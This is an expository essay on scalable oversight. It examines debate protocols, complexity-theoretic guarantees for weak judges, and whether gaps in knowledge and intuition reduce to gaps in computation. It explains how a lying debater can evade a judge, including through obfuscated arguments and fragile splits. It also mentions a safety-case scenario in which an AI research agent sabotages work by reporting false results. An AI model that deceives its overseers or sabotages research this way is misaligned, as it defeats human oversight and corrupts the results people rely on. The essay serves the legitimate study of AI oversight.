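# Whether Gaps in Knowledge and Intuition Reduce to Gaps in Computation

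## How a weak judge can check a strong system, and three ways the judge can fall short

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers already train AI systems by having people score or compare outputs, then making outputs like the preferred ones more common. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. For tasks where they cannot, researchers have proposed schemes in which AI systems help with the checking. Some of these schemes come with mathematical proofs that a limited judge, meaning the person or weaker system that must decide whether a stronger system's answer is right, will reach the right verdict. The proofs assume that the stronger system's advantage is computing power. A real system may also know things that the judge does not, or have intuitions about a subject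 that nobody can put into words, and it is less clear that the proofs apply in those cases.

People often judge answers they could not have produced. A driver takes an overheating car to a garage, where the mechanic diagnoses a blown head gasket and quotes a high price for the repair. The driver cannot make this diagnosis independently but still has to decide whether to pay. A second mechanic can help, especially one who gains by finding a mistake in the first diagnosis. This mechanic might say that the gasket is fine, that the radiator fan has stopped, and that anyone can see this by letting the engine get hot and looking at the fan. The driver can check that claim without knowing any more about engines than before.

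### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this kind of arrangement into a training method. Two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The developer trains a model by having it play many times, usually on both sides, so that it learns whatever wins. After training, the developer can use the opening answer and skip the debate. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treated whether that holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

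"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply, so it never covers beaches or average temperatures, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The full justification for the best answer would be the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is far too large to show anyone. But one path through the tree is evidence about the rest if two strong opponents chose it. Similarly, a novice can watch two masters play one game of Go, count the score at the end, and learn something about which of them plays better.

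Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need, to find out how much such a game could help a judge. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle when its memory is limited in the same way but its running time is not. Such a computer can search every line of play in a game of bounded length, or run a simulation for exponentially many steps, so PSPACE contains questions that a polynomial-time judge working alone seems unable to answer.

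The link between the two comes from adding one move at a time. Write *H(q)* for the judge's verdict on a question *q*. With no debaters, the judge can settle only the questions that *H* can answer directly, which make up the class P. Now let Alice offer a piece of evidence *x*. The answer is yes if some *x* exists that makes *H(q, x)* true, and this gives the class NP, the questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check once somebody has supplied the evidence. Let Bob reply with some *y* of his own, and Alice needs an *x* that survives every possible *y*:

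∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*

Each further round adds another "there is a move for Alice such that, for every move of Bob's". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape can express every question in PSPACE (a textbook theorem). So every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under whom Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

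The theorem assumes optimal play, which on the hardest problems takes more computing power than any real system has. It also lets the theorist choose a judging procedure to suit the problem, whereas a human judge has to use the one he or she already has. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results only analogies, but drew hope from them that a supervisor's weakness need not limit the system's strength.

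### A disputed sum

For example, suppose a judge has a list of eight numbers that add up to 177: 14, 27, 9, 31, 22, 18, 40, 16. Alice claims they add up to 187, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge will do only one short addition per round and look up one entry at the end. In each round, Alice has to split the disputed numbers into two halves and state a sum for each. The two sums have to add up to the total she claimed for those numbers. Bob then points to the half whose sum he considers false.

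| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's split | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight entries make 187 | 81 + 106 | Entries 5 to 8 |
| 2 | Entries 5 to 8 make 106 | 40 + 66 | Entries 7 and 8 |
| 3 | Entries 7 and 8 make 66 | 50 + 16 | Entry 7 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that the seventh entry is 50. The judge looks at the list, finds 40, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra ten elsewhere, but she couldn't avoid including it, because her halves must add up to her total. If she had claimed 177 and split it truthfully, every half Bob pointed to would have been correct and the last entry would have matched the list. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so a million entries take about twenty rounds.

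Irving and colleagues used the same halving on a much harder count, the number of primes up to 2ⁿ. After about *n* rounds, the debaters have narrowed the dispute to a single number. The judge, who has only added and subtracted until then, tests whether that number is prime.

The procedure has two requirements. First, Bob must be able to tell which half is false. He can do that here because he can add up the list himself, but on other problems Alice may be able to split a claim so that neither debater can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) aims to mitigate this obfuscated arguments problem. Second, the judge must be able to settle the last claim the dispute narrows to. This was trivial in the sum, because the judge had the whole list from the start and lacked only the patience to add it up.

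Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand a closely related scheme called amplification. In amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions. A model answers those, the person combines the answers, and the model then trains on the original question and the combined answer. The improved model can take on harder subquestions in the next pass. For the list above, the person would ask for the totals of the two halves and add them. Amplification also corresponds to PSPACE, since complexity theorists can define that class through either polynomially long games or polynomially deep recursion. Basic amplification relies on a person to find the weak spot by thinking of the right subquestions, while debate relies on a powerful opponent with a motive to find it.

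### Human judgment as an oracle

The 2018 theorem involves only the algorithm *H*, not a person. Later theory adds the person back as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers an algorithm's question in one step. Theorists make no assumption about how the box works inside.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) described a task as a set of instructions that consults the oracle wherever it calls for human judgment. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. An instruction in it is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a study has such a flaw requires consulting the oracle. The judge's access to the oracle represents asking actual people, and the debaters' access represents their ability to predict what people would say. The oracle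 can also cover other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings.

Human time is scarce, so the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits the number of queries to the human judge. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of queries stays the same however many steps the task takes. If an AI system drafted contracts, a human rater would check the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. An honest debater needs only a little more computation than the task does, and can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The guarantee covers only computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire record.

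Writing out the entire record takes a lot of work, and in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculated how many queries are needed if Alice instead splits her claims step by step. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random from those she said support the claim. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper overturns the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile, even if he finds no bad paper.

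Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If every split has fragility ρ and the argument is *d* levels deep, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. No protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better, and they say all earlier theoretical work on debate treated judgment that way. The judge's work can be reduced further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the individual bits that a judge must read.

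The debaters and the judge in the 2024 model all see the same input, hold the same instructions and can consult the same oracle. A debater differs from the judge only in the number of steps it can take, and a model of oversight with this feature is compute-only. In the simplest version of the 2024 model, the oracle also cannot be wrong, because the correct answer is defined as whatever the instructions produce when human judgment answers every query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in the paper on doubly-efficient debate that human judgment is fallible, and they suggested as future work a way to distinguish randomness in people's answers from uncertainty caused by the judge's lack of knowledge.

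### Computation, knowledge and intuition

A judge can fall short of a stronger system in at least three ways.

A *computational gap* exists when the stronger system can carry out more steps than the judge on the same information. For example, a judge with a million-line ledger may know how to add up the entries but be unable to finish.

A *knowledge gap* exists when the stronger system has learned from data or experience that the judge has not had. For example, a system trained on the letters of a defunct shipping company might report where a certain captain spent the spring of 1871. A judge that has never seen the letters may reason perfectly well and still not know where the captain was. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, described how a model that knows more than its overseers can suggest plans that look good to them and turn out badly.

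An *intuition gap* exists when the stronger system makes reliable judgments but neither it nor the judge can state checkable reasons for them. For example, an experienced clinician might usually be right when predicting that a patient with normal readings will be much worse by morning, but be able to say only that the patient does not look well. An AI system that has learned from many thousands of patient records might be right as often and have no better explanation.

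One system can be ahead in all of these ways at once. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) says the long-run difference between superhuman systems and people will probably extend across logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. From the start, researchers have also substituted one gap for another for convenience. In 2018 Irving and colleagues wanted to test debaters that think better than their judge, but most AI systems of the time were weaker than people, so they hid information from the judge instead. Two AI debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose them and 59.4% accurate when they were random. Irving and colleagues said that they had replaced "thinks better" with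 "knows more". They also said that the revealed pieces must be genuine in debates of this kind, since debating how a coin landed, for example, is not useful if the judge never sees the coin.

If the reduction argument is right, proofs about the computational gap also cover gaps in knowledge and intuition, because learned knowledge is itself the result of computation over data that the judge could inspect. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) are among those who see a mismatch. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, they observe that the literature takes the AI's advantage to be "largely computational", but they think the advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the universe that people have not learned.

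The answer matters most to people who must decide whether a system is safe to use and whose evidence includes such a proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows what that might look like. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for their most capable future models. The sketch, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Its tasks would take a person one to three working weeks. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent honest on all but a small fraction of questions, and the argument for this relies heavily on theory about debate. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make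 a strong case of this kind yet. One assumption it would need is "good human input", meaning that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that reach a human.

An agent of this kind could easily have all three advantages over its judge. It can run longer analyses, may have learned from thousands of experiments the judge never saw, and may have a sense of which results look suspicious. If proofs about computation cover all three advantages, an assessor checking the assumption about human input can concentrate on whether people answer small, well-posed questions carefully. Otherwise, the assessor also needs evidence that the judge has, or can get, the facts needed to answer the last small question. A judge without those facts may reward the wrong debater, and the mistake will look like an ordinary verdict in the training record.

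## The argument that learned knowledge is computation over data

A trained model gets its knowledge by running a fixed procedure on data. The reduction argument starts from that fact and concludes that theorists can safely ignore every advantage except computing power. It has five steps:

1. A trained model is the output of a computation, *M* = *A*(*D*, *r*). Here *A* is the training procedure, *D* is the training data, and *r* stands for the random choices that *A* uses, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples.
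2. The judge could inspect *D* and *r*.
3. A judge with enough time could perform or check every step of *A*.
4. Therefore, everything *M* believes follows by computation from things the judge could have.
5. Therefore, a compute-only model of oversight loses nothing.

The conclusion depends on including the data in the question. A compute-only model requires the debaters and the judge to see the same input, and they don't if only one side has read the shipping company's letters. If the input is the question about the captain together with every letter in the archive, both sides have the same input and differ only in how much of it they can work through. The same holds for systems that learn from the results of their own actions if someone keeps a complete log, since the log is then part of *D*.

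Much of the theory already treats the gap as computational. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes one version of the problem as whether a "computationally-bounded trusted verifier" can learn to solve tasks with help from a stronger, untrusted prover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that work on debate has largely studied what a judge can verify when computing resources are unequal. It adds that framing can change how people interpret evidence even when the evidence is true. Sharing *D* with the judge would not prevent this, so the reduction argument applies at best to what a judge could work out, not to how well a person would do it.

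### Four meanings of "in principle"

Steps 2 and 3 depend on what the judge could do in principle, which might mean at least four things.

The most generous reading gives the judge *unlimited time*. Step 3 is then true but of little use, because such a judge needs no help with anything. The judge could find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof 1,000 bits long by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer finished this search.

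Aaronson also gives an example in which a person can have an exact description of a number without knowing the number. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Exactly one number is the next prime after it, and a simple program would eventually find that number, but nobody would have claimed to know it. Aaronson attributes the difference to speed. There is a fast way to write out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, but no comparably fast method is known that provably finds the next prime. "Whatever *A*(*D*, *r*) would answer" is also an exact description, and a judge can have it without knowing the answer.

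Complexity theorists prefer to ask what the judge could do in *feasible time*, which usually means polynomial time. Training takes polynomial time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the standard estimate of six arithmetic operations per network parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. The judge in the 2018 debate theorem may take any polynomial number of steps, so if *D* is part of the input, the judge can retrain the network and close the gap before the debate starts. No human judge could do this, which is one reason to prefer the later models of debate that count the judge's queries or bits.

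A human lifetime is a far tighter limit. Training a small model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A person doing one operation per second would need nearly four trillion years, or about 275 times the age of the universe.

Finally, "in principle" might mean *at a cost close to that of training the model*, including the work of the judge and any AI helpers. This reading matters most in practice, because a developer that has just trained a model can perhaps afford to spend the same amount again on checking it, but not a thousand times as much.

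Debate can meet both of these tighter limits. If Alice misreports the result of training, Bob can rerun it with the same *r* and point to her first false step, as in the 2024 protocol. The judge then redoes one multiplication or looks up one training example. Each debater does roughly the work of one training run, and the judge needs a few minutes. The length of the computation is therefore not a serious objection to step 3.

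### Knowledge as the output of a computation one cannot do

In the 1980s, cryptographers asked how much a proof reveals besides the truth of what it proves. For example, showing someone a route that visits every town in a road network exactly once proves that such a route exists, but it also reveals the route. To measure this extra disclosure, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined knowledge in terms of computing power in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). Under their definition, a message conveys knowledge only if the recipient could not feasibly have computed it. A string of random bits contains plenty of information in the usual sense but conveys no knowledge, because the recipient could produce one by flipping coins. The three researchers compared the recipient to a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The reporter has no reason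 to call if the same conversation could have been typed out at home.

One of their protocols shows how fine the distinction can be. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a number *y* is not a square modulo *x*, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by *x*. The verifier picks a random number *z* and flips a coin, then sends the remainder of *z*² for heads or of *yz*² for tails. If *y* is not a square, *yz*² is not one either, so the prover can tell the two cases apart and say how the coin landed. If *y* is a square, both kinds of message look alike and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

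The verifier already knows how the coins landed, so the prover's answers convey only that *y* is not a square. But a verifier who cheats by sending 42 learns whether 42 is a square modulo *x*. Nobody knew a fast way to compute the answer when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) described this trick in the journal version of their paper, so the reply might convey knowledge.

Step 4 fits this definition well. A judge with *D* and enough time to run *A* gains no knowledge from *M*, whatever *M* answers. The judge does not need *r*, since fresh random choices produce a model from the same distribution. A judge who has *D* but lacks the time to run *A* may gain knowledge from every answer. All of that knowledge is the output of computation on data the judge already has, so under this definition a knowledge gap can be a computational gap.

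However, the definition assumes step 2. Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted their approach with earlier formal work on knowledge, in which everyone had infinite computing power but not everyone had witnessed the same events. If one person flips a coin and tells only a few others, the rest cannot work out the result by any calculation. Goldwasser and colleagues set such cases aside and studied knowledge about inputs that are open to everybody, as nature is to physicists.

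Some facts that look private can be computed from public data. Goldwasser and colleagues remarked in 1989 that a prover in a practical protocol would need some additional information to do its part efficiently. For example, someone who makes *x* by multiplying two large primes knows the factors because they chose them. The verifier did not see the primes being chosen, but *x* has only one prime factorization, so a verifier with enough time could find it. The prover's history saves the work of computing something that the public input already determines. The reduction argument works for every case like this one, but not for the coin.

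### When an overseer is at least as well informed as a model

A judge who has all of *D* still has to reach beliefs as good as the model's. Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, tried to define what this would take in *Towards formalizing universality*, a blog post online by January 2019. The post considers a computation *C*, such as training and using a neural network, and an overseer *A*[*C*], such as a debate with a human judge. (This *A* is not the training procedure.) The overseer may use *C* as a hint and should ideally need only slightly more computing power than *C*.

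Christiano determines what the overseer believes by asking it. For *C*, he allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from its behavior. For example, one might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects a certain line of play to end well for Black. The main restriction is that the method of interpretation must not do the difficult computation itself.

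The overseer should then be better informed than *C*. Christiano could not simply require it to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact can push some estimates the wrong way. An accurate report of dark clouds makes rain seem likelier on a day that stays dry. *Epistemic dominance* is therefore defined from the viewpoint of an observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those of *C*. The overseer dominates *C* if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

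E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her best estimate of *X* equals her best estimate of what the overseer believes about *X*. Suppose the overseer gives a bridge a 70% chance of needing repairs this year and *C* gives it 20%. An observer who hears both figures settles on 70%, because she trusts the overseer to have taken account of anything useful that *C* worked out. An overseer is *universal* if it dominates every *C* in this way, under every reasonable reading of what *C* believes.

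A universal overseer needs facts as well as reasoning, because it must know everything the observer knows. Christiano explains that a debate he judges might be universal from his own viewpoint, but a debate Alice judges can be universal from his viewpoint only if he believes she knows everything he knows. A proof that Alice can check arbitrarily long computations would not settle whether she has that knowledge.

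In Christiano's practical proposals, the missing facts come from *D*. In one, a human judges debates between systems that are trained jointly with the model and can cite individual examples from its dataset. Another uses an idealized form of amplification, in which people consult copies of themselves, who consult further copies. There, the overseer can look up entries in the dataset, and could also use interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a network, to relate the model's behavior to its training data.

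An overseer with access to examples can reconstruct the grounds for a belief. Suppose training searched through many simple programs and kept one that predicts well. This program uses the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, which the overseer has never considered. The overseer can work out what the axiom implies for each recorded case, compare that with what happened, and apply Bayes' theorem.

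For example, suppose that the axiom, if true, would predict Bob's bluffs at poker correctly 80% of the time, and that the only alternative is that the twitch means nothing, in which case the predictions would be right half the time. The overseer starts by giving the axiom one chance in 1,000. If its predictions are right in 48 of 60 recorded hands, that record is about 105,000 times as likely under the axiom as under the alternative, and the axiom's probability rises to 99%. The overseer can now follow the model's deductions from the axiom and reach the same conclusions. An axiom that started at one in a million would reach only about 10% on the same 60 hands, so the overseer needs a fair idea of how many candidates the search went through to set the starting probability.

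*Towards formalizing universality* extends this method to a program that answers questions by simulating physics. If the simulation has predicted well, the overseer can trust its laws of motion. But the simulation may track the atoms in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, while the overseer's questions are about Alice and Bob. The overseer must then find a "bridging" hypothesis that relates arrangements of atoms to facts about people, and check it against what else the overseer knows about them. Christiano was more worried about opaque reasoning that works, including an "alien" kind that resembles no human method.

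A system may also adopt a new method of reasoning that has no track record yet. Christiano suggests that the overseer can first understand the system that designed the method and then see why that system expected it to work.

Christiano was optimistic that a careful Bayesian could manage most of this, though he called the discussion speculative. He did not think any of the practical proposals were "plausibly universal without some additional mechanisms". Ideal debate or amplification assumes perfect optimization, which finds the right axiom or bridge with no computational effort, but a real overseer has to search for it. Learning the prior, which Barnes described, is one attempt to make that search feasible.

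### Reproducing an answer without a reason to believe it

The Bayesian overseer does much more than rerun the training, a difference that is unclear in step 4 of the reduction argument. Suppose *M*'s answer is that the captain was in Valparaíso in the spring of 1871. The judge can confirm, by rerunning *A* or refereeing a debate about its steps, that training on *D* produces a model that gives this answer. This does not confirm that the captain was there. If a clerk misdated a letter in *D*, every step of the training would still be correct, and rerunning it would reproduce the mistake.

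In a starker case, one model is trained on X-rays labeled "healthy" or "sick", and another on the same X-rays with every label reversed. Each model is the correct output of *A* on its own data. A judge who checks both computations will approve both, although the models disagree about nearly every patient. A debate about the training steps has the same limit, since it guarantees only that the procedure produces the answer.

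Christiano's definition allows for this problem. Two computations may reach the same beliefs, one by doing a lot of work and the other because somebody wrote the answer into it. An observer could reasonably trust the first and not the second, so dominance depends on both a system's beliefs and how it reached them.

A defender of the reduction argument could argue, without appealing to rerunning, that a judge who reasons well about *D* will reach *M*'s belief if *D* supports it, and loses nothing by ignoring the belief if *D* does not. This is a better argument, but it needs another assumption. Data support a conclusion only together with some view about which patterns are likely to continue. In the poker example, that view was the overseer's starting probability. A neural network's design also favors some patterns over others, and developers trust these biases largely because they have worked.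 If the judge's starting assumptions are worse than those built into the model, the judge could study all of *D* and still miss what the model learned.

The judge can also treat the model's success on new cases as evidence, much as people learn to trust a weather service without understanding its methods. This is a good reason to believe the model's answers, but it is strongest for questions like those whose answers are already known, and much weaker for a forecast about a new kind of experiment.

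### AlphaZero, AlphaFold and a locker code

How well the reduction argument works depends on where a model's knowledge came from. AlphaZero learned board games such as Go by playing against itself. AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence by training on structures that laboratories had measured. The third model in the table is hypothetical and has memorized a randomly chosen locker code.

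| Model | What it learned from | With unlimited time but no data, a judge could | With the data, a judge would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Work out perfect play | Time |
| AlphaFold | Measured protein structures | Try to simulate the physics | A reason to expect the patterns to hold for new proteins |
| Locker-code model | One private document | Only guess | A single lookup |

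AlphaZero is the best example for the argument. Finzi and colleagues note that it uses no human data and that the game rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting models are large and play better than any person. Standard measures of information do not capture this well. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program produces AlphaZero, so by this measure it contains little information.

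To get a more sensible answer, Finzi and colleagues limit the observer's computing time. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T*, they take the one that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data *X* once one has the program. The length |*P*| of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The other term measures what still looks random to such an observer. By this definition, computation alone can create information, because an observer with limited time cannot simply derive everything from the rules. AlphaZero's advantage over a judge who knows the rules is real, and it is entirely computational.

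Even so, more time may not give the judge the model's concepts. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the grid cell by cell, but one with less time does better to learn which shapes recur and how they move. The observer with less time therefore learns useful concepts that do not appear in the rules and that the other never needed.

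The locker code is the opposite case. Because it is random, it adds to the part of the data that looks random and almost nothing to the structure. Finzi and colleagues give the example of randomly generated API keys, which are passwords for software. A judge with the document can read the code, but a judge without it faces an information-theoretic limit that extra computing power does not help overcome. The argument works here only if step 2 is literally true, in which case there is hardly any computation left to do.

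With AlphaFold, the measurements and the computation both matter. If the laws of physics determine how a protein folds, a judge with unlimited time might not need the measurements, which would make them a shortcut like the factors of *x*. No actual judge has unlimited time. A judge who has the measured structures can withhold some of them from training and compare AlphaFold's predictions with the real shapes. This gives the judge a reason to trust predictions about similar proteins without understanding the network. Without the structures or a laboratory, the judge would have nothing to compare the predictions with, and rerunning the network would not show whether it was right.

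### Whether AI's advantage comes mostly from learning

Lechner and colleagues doubt AI's computational advantage because of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows, at least if the Turing machine is a quantum one. On this view, even superhuman AI is subject to the limits that complexity theory describes. They conclude that it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, let alone the PSPACE-hard problems in the original debate theorem. They suggest that if AlphaFold appears to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the particular cases that nature produces.

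The extended Church–Turing thesis does not imply this on its own. One also has to assume that Turing machines cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which is unproven because P versus NP is still open. An advantage over people does not always come from new facts about the universe. AlphaZero, for example, outplays people but learned from only the rules of its games.

The obvious reply to Lechner and colleagues is that learning is itself computation over data. AlphaFold's knowledge of proteins came from a polynomial-time training procedure, as step 1 describes. Neither the reduction argument nor the 2024 debate protocol requires an AI system to solve NP-hard problems. Lechner and colleagues' objection is therefore a good one against the PSPACE theorem as a picture of real systems, but a weaker one against compute-only models in general. However, explaining how the model's knowledge arose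 helps the judge only if the judge has the data too. Lechner and colleagues are talking about facts that people have not learned, and some of those may rest on measurements that no judge has seen.

Their theorems address a different problem, in which the debaters are the ones who lack knowledge. In each round, the environment poses a question, a debater called the Proposer suggests an answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The judge applies a fixed standard that determines the right answer to every question under ideal play. The debaters know only that the standard belongs to some class of possible standards, and must learn it from the verdicts. For each class, Lechner and colleagues define a number *d*, the *debate learning dimension*, and prove that it equals the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomizing.

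Rivalry can make this learning harder. In one of their examples, the same question comes up every round, and the Proposer has to guess both the answer and the argument that would settle it. It gets both wrong with probability 1/4. A Responder that cares only about its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because it could lose every round whatever it does. The wrong answer may then win forever, so the expected number of mistakes is at least a quarter of the number of rounds. If the Responder instead minimizes its regret, which ignores rounds it could not have won, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5. In another example, debaters who minimize regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

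Lechner and colleagues come closest to modeling a judge who lacks facts in a version where up to *k* verdicts are wrong. For some classes of standards, every learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*, and a randomized strategy for cooperating debaters keeps the expected number to at most 16*kd* for any class. In ordinary online learning, by comparison, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. Missing facts could cause wrong verdicts, but the theorems take *k* as given. A judge who has seen none of a body of evidence might be wrong whenever a question depends on it, and *k* would then grow with the number of such questions.

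## Data too large for a human lifetime

Nobody could read all of the training data, which the reduction argument assumes a judge could inspect. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read 87.6 million words a year, or about 7 billion in 80 years. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 language model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Four tokens make roughly three English words, so this is about 11.7 trillion words, or 1,670 lifetimes of reading.

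Working eight hours per working day, 39,000 people could read all the text in ten years. But each person would see only about one part in 39,000 of it, so they could all miss a pattern that appears only when someone compares letters from two different archives. The word count also leaves out images, recordings and logs of a system's own actions.

A judge might get around the limit by having the debaters find the few items that decide a dispute and reading only those. Alternatively, someone could replace the data with a summary that a person can assess.

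### Letting the debaters do the reading

Many questions about a huge body of data depend on very little of it. If Alice says that some letter places the captain in Valparaíso in the spring of 1871, she can produce the letter. If she says that no letter places him anywhere else that spring, Bob can refute her by producing one that does. The judge reads only one letter in either case, however large the archive is.

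Checking a layered argument takes more reading, but often far less than you would expect from its size. Suppose a conclusion rests on 99 claims, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has about 9.5 billion claims. If every split is as robust as the two-thirds majority in Li and colleagues' example, which has a fragility of 4, their protocol needs on the order of 4⁵ tries, or about 1,000, to find a flaw.

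Debaters have more trouble pointing to the deciding items when they disagree about what a model would learn from the data, since every example may have changed the model slightly. They could instead halve the training run, as they did the disputed sum. Alice would describe the computer's memory at the midpoint of training, and Bob would choose which half of the run to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that this works for any computation, but the judge needs more time when the computation uses more memory. A snapshot of Llama 3 during training contains at least 405 billion numbers, which would take almost 13,000 years to read at one per second.

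*Cross-examination* avoids this problem. The judge can look up individual entries in Alice's record without reading the rest, and the participants can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate. With language models, they can do this by running the same model again with the earlier messages deleted. Lying is harder because the copies have to give consistent answers.

Alice can then write out every step, and the judge reads only the step Bob disputes and the entries it depends on. For a computation of *T* steps, with questions of length *l* to the human oracle, the judge's time grows in proportion to *l* log *T*. Making the training run a thousand times longer therefore adds little to the judge's work.

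That version treats human judgment as fixed, but people disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyzed a version in which each human answer is random. Alice now states a probability for each step, such as a 75% chance that a person would find a study flawed. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the sum determines the step's outcome, so neither can control it alone. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls people on that step.

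This protocol is efficient only if small errors have little effect on the final answer. It suits a question like "What share of the letters speak well of the captain?", because misreading a few letters hardly changes the share. Misreading even one letter would reverse the answer to whether the number of favorable letters is odd, so the protocol is unsuited to that question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If a change in the oracle shifts the probability of each human answer by at most 1%, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than *K*%. The number of human judgments grows with *K*² and does not otherwise depend on the length of the computation.

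However, a number that does not grow can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol polls people about 20 million times (192 × 150² × log 100) on the disputed step. This figure comes from a proof, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. Even so, a developer would need to work out the constant before assuming that a constant number of polls is practical.

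### Checking a training run with about a hundred bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's reading in bits. The computation is a circuit of *s* gates, each with two input bits and one output bit. Alice's record lists the output of every gate. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob disputes, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits, which are Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough.

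The largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, counting six per parameter per token. If each operation needs 10,000 gates, *s* is about 3.8 × 10²⁹. Its base-2 logarithm rounds up to 99, so the judge reads 102 bits, slightly less than 13 characters of ordinary computer text (104 bits). If each operation needs a thousand times as many gates, the judge reads ten more bits.

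The judge cannot do much better than this. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, could look in fewer than 2*ˡ* different places across all possible debates. Input bits that the judge could never read cannot affect the verdict, so if the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. At 17 bits per token, the Llama 3 corpus has about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, so a question that depends on all of them requires the judge to read at least 48 bits.

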